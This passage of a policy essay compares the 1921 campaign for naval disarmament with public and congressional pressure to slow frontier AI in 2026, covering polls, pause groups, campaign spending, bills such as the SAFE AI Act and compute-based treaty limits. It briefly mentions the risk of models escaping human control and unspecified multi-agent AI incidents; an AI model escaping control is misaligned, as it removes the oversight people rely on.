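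This can be reconciled with NBC's exit poll, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics. A voter who cared most about prices could also call AI a major factor, but would not be counted under AI when asked to pick one issue. NBC also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity bills.

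Buchanan's result suggests that very few people will choose a candidate only because of AI. But he also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A member of Congress could therefore expect voters to tolerate a vote for AI restraint, but not to reward a campaign centered on it very much.

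Voters cared more when the question was local. In November, opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

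These votes are only partly about AI. People complained about electricity, water and the environment, and someone who votes against a data center may happily use a chatbot that runs in another county. Persily thought the objections were reasonable but that wider anxieties about AI also affected how people saw data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works".

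The votes could still slow AI, whatever the voters intended, because training and running frontier models takes a great deal of computing power. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. But developers could build in other states or countries instead, so a local ban may not reduce the total number of data centers.

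### Groups that want a ban or a pause

The best-known demand for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research; Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations.

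Bannon and Rice could sign the same text because it did not settle who would enforce the ban or which existing systems came close to falling under it. The two conditions also made the text easier to support, because researchers could sign whether they expected the safety problems to be solved in ten years or never.

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. Such a treaty would apply sooner than a ban on superintelligence because it would stop work on the next generation of models. PauseAI relies on volunteers and protests. The protests have been small, and one outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew about 60 people. A photograph published with Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too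 fast* (2026) shows a "small group", according to the caption, supporting restrictions outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, focuses on legislators. It briefs members of parliament individually and asks them to sign a public statement on the dangers of superintelligence. More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed it by December 2025. Their support probably helps the campaign more than the same number of marchers would, though signing a statement commits them to very little.

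### Groups that want a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Much of their concern was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The signers asked for less than an immediate pause, but they knew the work firsthand and had more to lose than most people who sign petitions.

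Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

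PauseAI and Amodei can both say they want AI to develop more slowly, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow several new generations of models within a few years, while a treaty like PauseAI's might allow none. A poll whose only question is whether AI is moving too fast would not distinguish between these positions.

Some groups ask for rules without mentioning the speed of AI development. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they argued that the government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards. They also called for mandatory independent audits and a federal law that lets states go further. Their reasons included "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI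 incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts.

The coalition could agree on these demands because each group could use them for its own purposes. An independent audit, for example, might check whether a model could escape human control or whether a chatbot endangers teenagers. The same groups would have found it much harder to agree on whether to stop training new models.

### Anthropic as ally and target

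Anthropic has helped this movement more than any other frontier company has, but many people in the movement distrust it. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the main bill already before the House. He thought it might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Safety advocates widely criticized the draft. Anthropic told reporters that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

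On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop commitments to pause on its own. Their newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, a report in The Next Web, describes signers ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

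Over a thousand people agreed about Anthropic, but their views differ so much that this hardly makes them allies on policy. A safety researcher might sign because they thought Anthropic was moving too fast, and an accelerationist because they thought its warnings were hypocritical or helped to justify regulation. The statement is better evidence that people who want restraint are divided. Some think a safety-minded company at the frontier can push for good laws, while others think it speeds up the race by being there. This argument is awkward for the employees who signed the July letter, since they want their government to help slow the work they are paid to do.

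### Jobs, children, copyright and data centers

Many people who would never join PauseAI have a narrower worry about jobs. In AP-NORC's poll, protecting American workers mattered about as much to people as keeping AI under human control. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who could imagine "a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night on the interstate. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared taking on debt to learn a skill that AI would then replace.

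Unions have started to turn this into political spending. The American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and some AI-industry employees support Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that attacks candidates it considers friendly to the AI industry. But the teachers' federation does not want to get rid of AI, and in July 2025 it accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers to use it. A union can want bargaining power over a technology without wanting less of it. Mamo conceded that nobody yet had a robust set of policies to offer workers.

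Parents have been the most effective witnesses on chatbots. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, sued Character.AI in 2024 and testified before a Senate subcommittee the following year. Common Sense Media, which advises families about technology, signed the September letter to the Senate. Mothers have been prominent in this campaign, but they have mostly organized as parents rather than through women's organizations.

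Writers, musicians and actors object mainly to companies training models on their work without permission. More than 10,000 signed a statement against the practice when it appeared in October 2024. Companies could satisfy this demand by paying for licenses, which would make training more expensive, but a company with enough money could continue at the same speed.

Churches have so far contributed more moral authority than organization. Pope Leo XIV said shortly after his election in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution, like the one Leo XIII addressed. That December, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that safety advocates hoped the Pope could rally support for regulation. In the United States, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged President Trump in a 2025 letter to support responsible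 development and avoid machines that nobody could control. Neither the Pope's remarks nor the letter led to anything like a campaign in individual congregations.

Supporters of these narrower aims greatly outnumber the members of the ban and pause groups, and many could get what they want without slowing frontier AI development. Mamo thought voters were angry less about any one thing than about feeling that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. If he is right, more of them might support a slowdown than their specific complaints suggest, but he was describing conversations in a few campaigns.

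### Campaign money and the November 2026 elections

AI played its first large role in a general election through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to the figures Gage used, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups that wanted more safety rules or attacked the industry's influence spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million.

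Leading the Future was the main group on the side favoring lighter regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million. On the safety side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose affiliated super PACs supported candidates of both parties. The spending advantage is a poor measure of popular support for restraint because so much of the money on both sides came from people and companies building or funding AI.

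Lists of supporters have a similar problem. In the spring of 2026 Build American AI, a pro-industry group, was promoting a list of more than 500,000 supporters. According to Transformer, the group had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar a name.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress easily, and industry-backed candidates did badly. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races that Gage lists, including the South Carolina Senate race, where Annie Andrews beat the candidate she called "Data Center Darline". Hashim counts South Carolina as the group's only competitive race. Another industry-side group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

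Gage also credits two groups opposed to the industry's money, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, with defeating all 11 candidates they targeted, though the actual number is ten because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio appears on both lists. Most of the candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the national swing toward Democrats.

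The candidates' party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI argument paid for the advertisements. The Democrats Public First supported won and most of the Republicans it supported lost, although it supported both for the same reason. In Florida's 25th district, it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future backed.

Hashim concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voter anxiety about AI and technology. The polls fit Hashim's view better. General anxiety could have helped Democrats a little almost everywhere, but Cygnal's 1 percent figure makes it unlikely that it produced a landslide.

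The elections changed what politicians were prepared to do about AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, predicts more congressional oversight and enforcement. It advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Hashim expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money. An incumbent who had worried about Leading the Future in the summer could now see that it had lost its competitive races and still had more than $20 million unspent.

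### Bills before Congress

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, recounts this in her opinion article *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). The vote showed that the Senate would not simply leave AI to the companies, but agreeing on a federal law was much harder than keeping state laws possible. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September 2026, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

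The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would make existing systems illegal. This is a serious problem for any ban based on precursors, because a definition narrow enough to spare current models may apply too late to stop the next ones. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the new Congress.

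Three other proposals are closer to what a majority might pass. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
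|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Order corrections or pause a model | Approve a model before release | Block release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Republican sponsor | None on the revised bill | None | Maloy |

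Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, in the summer of 2026. She revised it to give evaluators access inside the largest companies and to require companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order a company to pause a model if it failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. But the revised bill does not set binding federal safety standards, which were the minimum demand in the September letter.

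Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three because models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

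Only SAFE AI deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the government's main AI testing office require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop frontier models. The office could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues read this power as enough to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would therefore allow something close to Casar's narrower ban, but it would leave the decision to officials, and a Commerce Department that wanted faster development might never use the power.

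The draft's other weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the bill became law in March 2027, most measures would begin in September 2028.

Any of these bills would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. On 4 November Hashim thought the Democrats might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. He thought Trump might sign a strong bill because AI companies were softening their opposition and the midterms had damaged the advisers who opposed regulation, though he admitted nothing about Trump was certain. Maloy is so far the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, so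 an override looks very unlikely.

### The case against restraint

Trump has opposed slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. The concern is reasonable if frontier AI brings military or economic power, since Chinese companies could continue even if American ones paused. Many voters have different priorities. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly less than half of adults considered competition with China a very important aim of AI policy, about 30 percentage points fewer than wanted AI under human control.

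Trahan replies that the China argument "has also been debunked". California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and many of the world's top AI companies are still in the state. This is a good answer to people who said that even basic transparency rules would make America lose its lead. It does not answer the objection to a slowdown, because California did not ask any company to slow down. The July letter and PauseAI's treaty proposal address that problem more seriously by calling for international arrangements, but they depend on China's agreement and on some way to verify its compliance.

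Opponents also point to what people would lose. Leading the Future's supporters believe AI will bring abundance, and restraint would delay any medical or scientific advance that depends on stronger models. CBS News found that Americans were pessimistic about AI overall but optimistic about scientific advances from it. About half of adults already use chatbots. How much people would lose from a delay depends on its length and on which systems it covered. The loss from a 60-day wait would be very small compared with that from a long pause, and a limit on frontier training would not have to stop hospitals from using the models they already have.

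The third objection is "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, applied the phrase to Amodei's November plan, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A large company can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor cannot, and the leaked Anthropic draft gave critics some reason to suspect the company's proposals. But capture cannot explain most of the support for restraint. Consumer groups, parents and teachers' unions do not profit when Anthropic's rivals face higher costs, and some safety groups want limits that would hurt Anthropic directly.

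The companies' positions are also hard to fit into two camps. Brockman helped fund the main campaign for lighter regulation, and in early December he and Altman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued that his party should respond to voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. By then, much of the argument in Washington was about who would write the safeguards and whether they could require a company to stop.

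### Opinion in Britain and China

The British appear to favor restraint at least as much as Americans do. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, commissioned by ControlAI in January 2025, 60 percent supported outlawing AI models smarter than humans, and 87 percent wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI favors a ban and chose the subject, and the poll is almost two years old, so the figures are best treated as a sign of broad sympathy. A hundred parliamentarians backed the campaign, but Britain still had no law on frontier AI.

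Polls suggest that people in China view AI much more favorably than Americans do. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Ipsos also asked about products, so someone who liked them could still want strict limits on superintelligence. Chinese citizens have little freedom to organize a campaign against their government's technology policy, so it is hard to tell how many would join one.

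## The pressure of 1921 and the pressure over AI compared

Campaigners against frontier AI have mostly looked for lessons in the 1980s, not in 1921. Their model is the nuclear freeze movement, which demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. The defense analyst Randall Forsberg published the proposal in 1980. That year, 59 percent of voters in three Massachusetts state Senate districts approved it, and in June 1982 about a million people marched to New York's Central Park to support it. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) argues that opponents of AI should copy the movement's simple demand and broad coalition.

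Writers disagree about what the nuclear freeze movement achieved. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The Reagan administration rejected the proposal, but Cortright (2024), who took part in the movement, credits it in *Peace Movements and Policy* with softening Reagan's language and persuading Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an online discussion about AI protests, includes an estimate that the movement had 20 to 40 percent of the influence on Reagan's change of course and 5 to 15 percent on the later treaties. These figures are guesses, though more cautious than the claims the movement's admirers usually make.

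The Washington conference is a more encouraging precedent in one way, because within months of the campaigners' first rallies, the President called the meeting they wanted. The table compares the main parts of that campaign with their counterparts today.

| Part | 1921 | December 2026 | The AI case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple demand | Call a conference | Anything from a short wait to a ban | Weaker |
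| Visible cost | Taxes for battleships | Electricity bills, jobs, data centers | Stronger locally |
| Membership bodies | Churches, women's organizations, unions | Unions and advocacy groups, few congregations | Weaker so far |
| Sponsor in Congress | A senator from the President's party | Several sponsors, mostly Democrats | Different |
| Bill that had to pass | Naval appropriation bill | Yearly defense bills, which do not fund the companies' frontier research | Weaker |
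| Press support | The New York World and others | Opinion magazines on both sides | Unclear, probably weaker |
| Organized opposition | Nationalist newspapers and some officers | Campaign groups with AI industry money | Weaker |
| Willing foreign government | Britain, and Japan with reservations | China, so far only for talks | Weaker |

### The demand and the cost

In *How to Save the World*, a study of movements against nuclear weapons, Meyer finds that they grow around demands "that might fit on a placard". "Freeze AI Now", the slogan of a national walkout on 20 October 2026, is short enough to fit on one. Irreplaceable organized the walkout. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions had launched the group in August, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the Women's March, National Nurses United and Public Citizen.

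The slogan does not specify who would freeze what, or for how long. According to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026), the protesters wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* asks politicians to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", but postpones developing a shared federal agenda until 2027. A member of Congress who agreed with the marchers in October would not have known from these demands which bill to support, whereas a member who favored disarmament in 1921 could support Borah's resolution.

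Forsberg's proposal was also clearer about foreign rivals, since it would have bound the Soviet Union as well as the United States. An AI freeze that bound only American companies would face the objection about China.

The cost of AI is easier to see than the cost of a battleship was. Taxpayers in 1921 needed someone like Harriet Connor Brown to show them the cost on a chart, while a family near a data center can look at the building and their own electricity bill. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, a September 2026 opinion article in *In These Times*, describes people of varied politics turning against the industry. Campaigners have also won local votes, an opportunity the disarmament movement of 1921 never had.

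But private companies pay for training runs, so stopping one would not save taxpayers money the way stopping a battleship would have. Many local complaints could also be resolved without restricting frontier AI. A sign outside OpenAI's office during the walkout read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and a company could meet that demand by using a different cooling system.

### Members and sponsors

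About two dozen people attended the rally outside OpenAI, one of many held across 50 cities and campuses. Three days earlier, 7 to 9 million people had joined the No Kings demonstrations against President Trump, according to International Viewpoint's *Millions Join No Kings Demonstrations for Free and Fair Elections*. That is a socialist magazine's estimate and may be high, but even a tenth of it would be far more than the turnout at OpenAI. The American Federation of Teachers, which also spends money on AI politics, helped lead the larger protest. American organizations can still bring out enormous crowds, but they have not yet done so over AI.

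The most obvious gap in the pressure over AI is the lack of church organizing. The Federal Council of Churches did much of the organizing in 1921, and Lovely cites Henry Maar's history of the nuclear freeze, which calls the Catholic bishops the movement's "moral backbone". No religious body has organized anything similar about AI.

It may be too early to judge. Irreplaceable was about two months old when it held its walkout, and Frederick Libby's clearing house was founded only after Harding called his conference. The organizations of 1921 also exaggerated their reach by counting members they had not consulted, so the gap between the two movements is probably smaller than it looks from the membership figures.

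AI restraint has more sponsors in Congress than naval disarmament had in December 1920. Borah, however, was a Republican pressing a Republican administration, and by May 1921 Harding's party could no longer ignore him. Most of today's sponsors are Democrats or, like Bernie Sanders, vote with them, though Celeste Maloy is a Republican. From January the sponsors can expect sympathetic committee chairs, which Borah never had, but they will find it harder than he did to divide the President's supporters.

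Support from people who build the technology gives the AI campaign an advantage that nobody had in 1921. Meyer finds that large movements usually follow a split among experts and officials, when the losing side turns to the public for help. A contributor to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, writing in about 2023, was pessimistic because a pause then had few allies among the political elite. That assessment is now out of date. Irreplaceable's page for the walkout quotes Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Senator Chris Murphy, along with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

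### The press, the opposition and foreign governments

A counterpart to the New York World is hard to find. The Nation published Lovely's article, and National Review published Rothman's reply to the freeze campaign. The division isn't purely partisan, since the conservative site Townhall ran *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026), in which a retired colonel argues for applying the lessons of nuclear policy to AI. But these are separate opinion articles, not a sustained campaign like the World's.

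Opponents of restraint are better organized than the big-navy newspapers were. Action Network's campaign page *No AI money in politics* describes Leading the Future as a $200 million super PAC. That is several times what all the groups favoring lighter regulation had spent by early November. Still, the AI companies and their investors have far more at stake than a shipyard with one government contract. Supporters of restraint make threats too. Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026) reports that in October the group Guardrails Action warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. The National Woman's Party turned down a very similar plan in February 1921.

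The administration currently opposes compulsory limits on AI. When the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Britain and Japan each had their own reasons to negotiate in 1921, but China's position on AI is less clear. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. Afterward the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for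 some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. So China has accepted talks but has not publicly offered to limit anything. Hughes's first inquiries in July 1921 also asked only whether governments would come and talk, so the prospects for agreeing on limits with China could improve quickly.

### Is the AI constituency more divided?

The AI movement seems more divided than the movement of 1921 in its demands but not, as is commonly thought, in its beliefs. The coalition of 1921 included pacifists who wanted no warships, a labor leader who wanted to keep pacifists out, and both supporters and opponents of the League. The AI coalition is no more unusual a mix. *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats* (Greenfield, 2026), a hostile column that also accuses the movement of Chinese connections, places Sanders, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten and Steve Bannon at the same "Pro-Human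 Assembly". Ordinary Democrats and Republicans also hold unusually similar views on AI.

The campaigners of 1921 could ignore their differences because they were asking for a conference, and nobody had to agree in advance on the size of the navy that would result. A demand about AI could unite campaigners in the same way only if people with different aims could support it without giving up those aims.

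An international conference comes closest to a shared demand. The AI company employees who signed the July letter asked for an international effort on tools for pacing development, and PauseAI's treaty would need negotiations before anyone could sign it. R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes any enforceable limit in *AI Dialogue with China* but welcomes talks with Beijing. A senator worried about China could also vote for a conference.

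It has weaknesses as a popular cause. It offers no immediate help to a parent worried about chatbots or a truck driver worried about work. Trump could also say that he is already holding the talks. Meyer finds that mobilization declines once institutions appear capable of managing a problem, so a friendly summit statement might weaken the campaign without limiting any models. Other countries might object as well. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, thinks governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it serve as cover for entrenching American labs. A conference that froze everyone's present position, as the 5:5:3 ratio roughly did, might entrench those labs.

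A licensing law is less likely to unite people, although consumer groups and safety researchers could both support one and Congress could pass it without waiting for China. It would let companies continue developing AI, which people who want a ban oppose, and smaller developers would worry about the expense. Members of Congress would also have to vote on who grants the license and what a company must prove to get it. Specifics also divided the Senate in 1921, when it was unanimous about a conference but split over the number of sailors.

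A ban on superintelligence is easy to explain and has attracted the most impressive list of signers, but it has united legislators much less. In Congress it has the same problem as Borah's original 50 percent cut, because members would have to accept a definite loss before they know what other countries will do. They would also have to define superintelligence.

By December a conference was therefore the most promising common request, but the newest campaigns had chosen the word "freeze". The two are compatible, because a freeze that applied to both the United States and China, as Forsberg's would have applied to the United States and the Soviet Union, would require a conference to arrange it. Campaigners could ask for a conference and still call for a freeze.

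### A Borah amendment for AI

The amendment described here is the author's construction, intended to test the comparison, and is not a proposal before Congress.

The amendment would authorize and request the President to invite China, and probably Britain, to a conference. The delegates would have to promptly seek an agreement under which each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation and, for five years, keep its largest runs below an agreed ceiling. The delegates would choose both numbers, because writing them into the amendment would invite a fight over them. The amendment itself would not restrict any company's training in the meantime.

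Today's defense appropriation bill is the direct descendant of the naval bill that carried Borah's amendment. It is still a major bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. But it has less power to force a decision than the naval bill had. The committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated 15 November, six weeks after the start of the fiscal year it covers. When Congress is late, it usually passes a temporary law that continues the old funding, and in fiscal 2025 the military operated under one for the entire year for the first time. Both chambers also have rules against general legislation in spending bills, although they can set these aside.

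The National Defense Authorization Act is a better choice. It sets policy for the Pentagon but leaves funding to the appropriation bill, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. By mid-October, the House had passed its 2027 version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). AI would fit in the act, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) asks Congress to include safeguards on military AI in it. With only weeks left in the present Congress, a sponsor would do better to wait for the 2028 bill, which the new Democratic majorities will write.

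Harding could carry out the naval treaty by giving orders to his own navy, but private companies own the frontier AI models. An American promise to limit training would mean little unless an agency could enforce it against those companies, perhaps with the power over capability growth in the SAFE AI draft. The amendment would lose its easy majority if the sponsor included that power, but if the sponsor left it for later, the Chinese delegates could reasonably ask whether the Americans were able to keep their word.

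The White House would oppose the amendment if it still preferred voluntary arrangements, and so would the industry's campaign groups. They would probably argue, as R Street does, that the talks should avoid "binding commitments, and verifiable metrics". Committee leaders might object that commercial AI does not belong in a defense bill. Some supporters of a ban would probably think the amendment too weak, as the Women's Peace Union thought of every partial measure.

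The cleverest response would be a Republican substitute congratulating the President on the dialogue he had already begun, like the one Stephen Porter's committee offered Harding. The original sponsors would then have to decide how much they cared about the wording. Harding accepted Borah's text partly because he hoped "to build political capital" with a popular cause, according to the U.S. Navy's history. Trump cannot run again, so the benefit would go mainly to other Republicans, who would need to persuade him to help them.

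The amendment might well pass by a large margin, since members would lose nothing by voting for it. For the same reason, the margin would be little evidence of how many of them would vote to stop a training run. A president could also sign the act and do nothing, as Wilson did with the similar request of 1916.

### Whether AI can be counted like warships

Fewer writers on AI have drawn on the naval treaty than on the freeze. R Street treats the treaty as a warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, cites the naval treaty as a model of precision because it named the ships to be scrapped. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) finds that opinion is similarly divided on arms control in general, which some consider a useful guide to AI and others a distraction.

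The most common objection is that battleships were, in the words of the defense website 19FortyFive, "easy to define and hard to hide". By the count in Arms Control Wonk (2012), Hughes proposed that Britain give up four new ships and 19 old ones, and anybody could have checked whether it had. R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because counting a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) does not show what the model can do.

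R Street is right about parameters, but the draft treaty instead counts the arithmetic operations used in training. Its notes describe models trained with about 10²² operations as apparently harmless so far, and it would prohibit further training of existing models beyond 10²³. It also allows officials to change the thresholds, which they would have to do often because a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same computation, whereas a new idea could not turn a 35,000-ton battleship into a 70,000-ton one. Computation is therefore a worse measure than tonnage, but like tonnage in 1921, it may be the best one available.

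Checking the numbers is another problem. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that data centers and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to hand over records of how they used their chips. Special hardware might confirm the amount of computation without revealing the training method. He worries that better monitoring exposes more secrets, and that hiding those secrets leaves more doubt about cheating. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

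Daley's example is less ambitious than a ceiling. The two countries would declare large training runs, and a joint office would compare the declarations with inventories of chips, giving each side warning of what the other was doing. This is probably the more realistic aim for a first conference, although campaigners may find it hard to rally public support for a joint office.

### Cheating, money and benefits

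R Street's main historical lesson is that a party that breaks an agreement gains on those that keep it. It writes that Japan withdrew from the naval treaty in 1934 and began unrestricted building, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. It leaves out that Japan gave notice in December 1934 but was bound by the treaty until the end of 1936, so its rivals had two years to prepare. Two years is a very long time in AI, where a new model can be out of date within months, and this makes R Street's other example more troubling. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons program anyway. A government that hid a training run might similarly gain a great deal before anyone noticed.

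More fundamentally, Daley questions whether rivals would want an agreement at all. Limits suit countries that expect to stay roughly equal. If a lead in AI lasted and proved decisive, the country in front would have little reason to accept even monitoring. American admirals could have made a similar argument in 1921, when the United States was on course to have the world's largest fleet. Harding gave up that lead partly because Congress might not have paid for the fleet.

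Probably the best objection to the comparison is that Congress paid for battleships and could stop paying, but it does not fund most frontier AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons, because each can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. They do not need an appropriation from Congress to do so. The nuclear freeze movement had the same advantage as the campaigners of 1921, since Congress could cut off money for nuclear tests.

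Legislators can forbid AI development they don't fund, but only by passing a new law, whereas battleship construction needed a new vote every year to continue. Campaigners have looked for other ways to make AI companies unsure whether their work can continue. In November a coalition of nonprofits sued five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to freeze advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Local refusals to allow data centers may be more effective, because a company that cannot count on electricity and land has some of the same doubts about its plans that Harding had about his ships.

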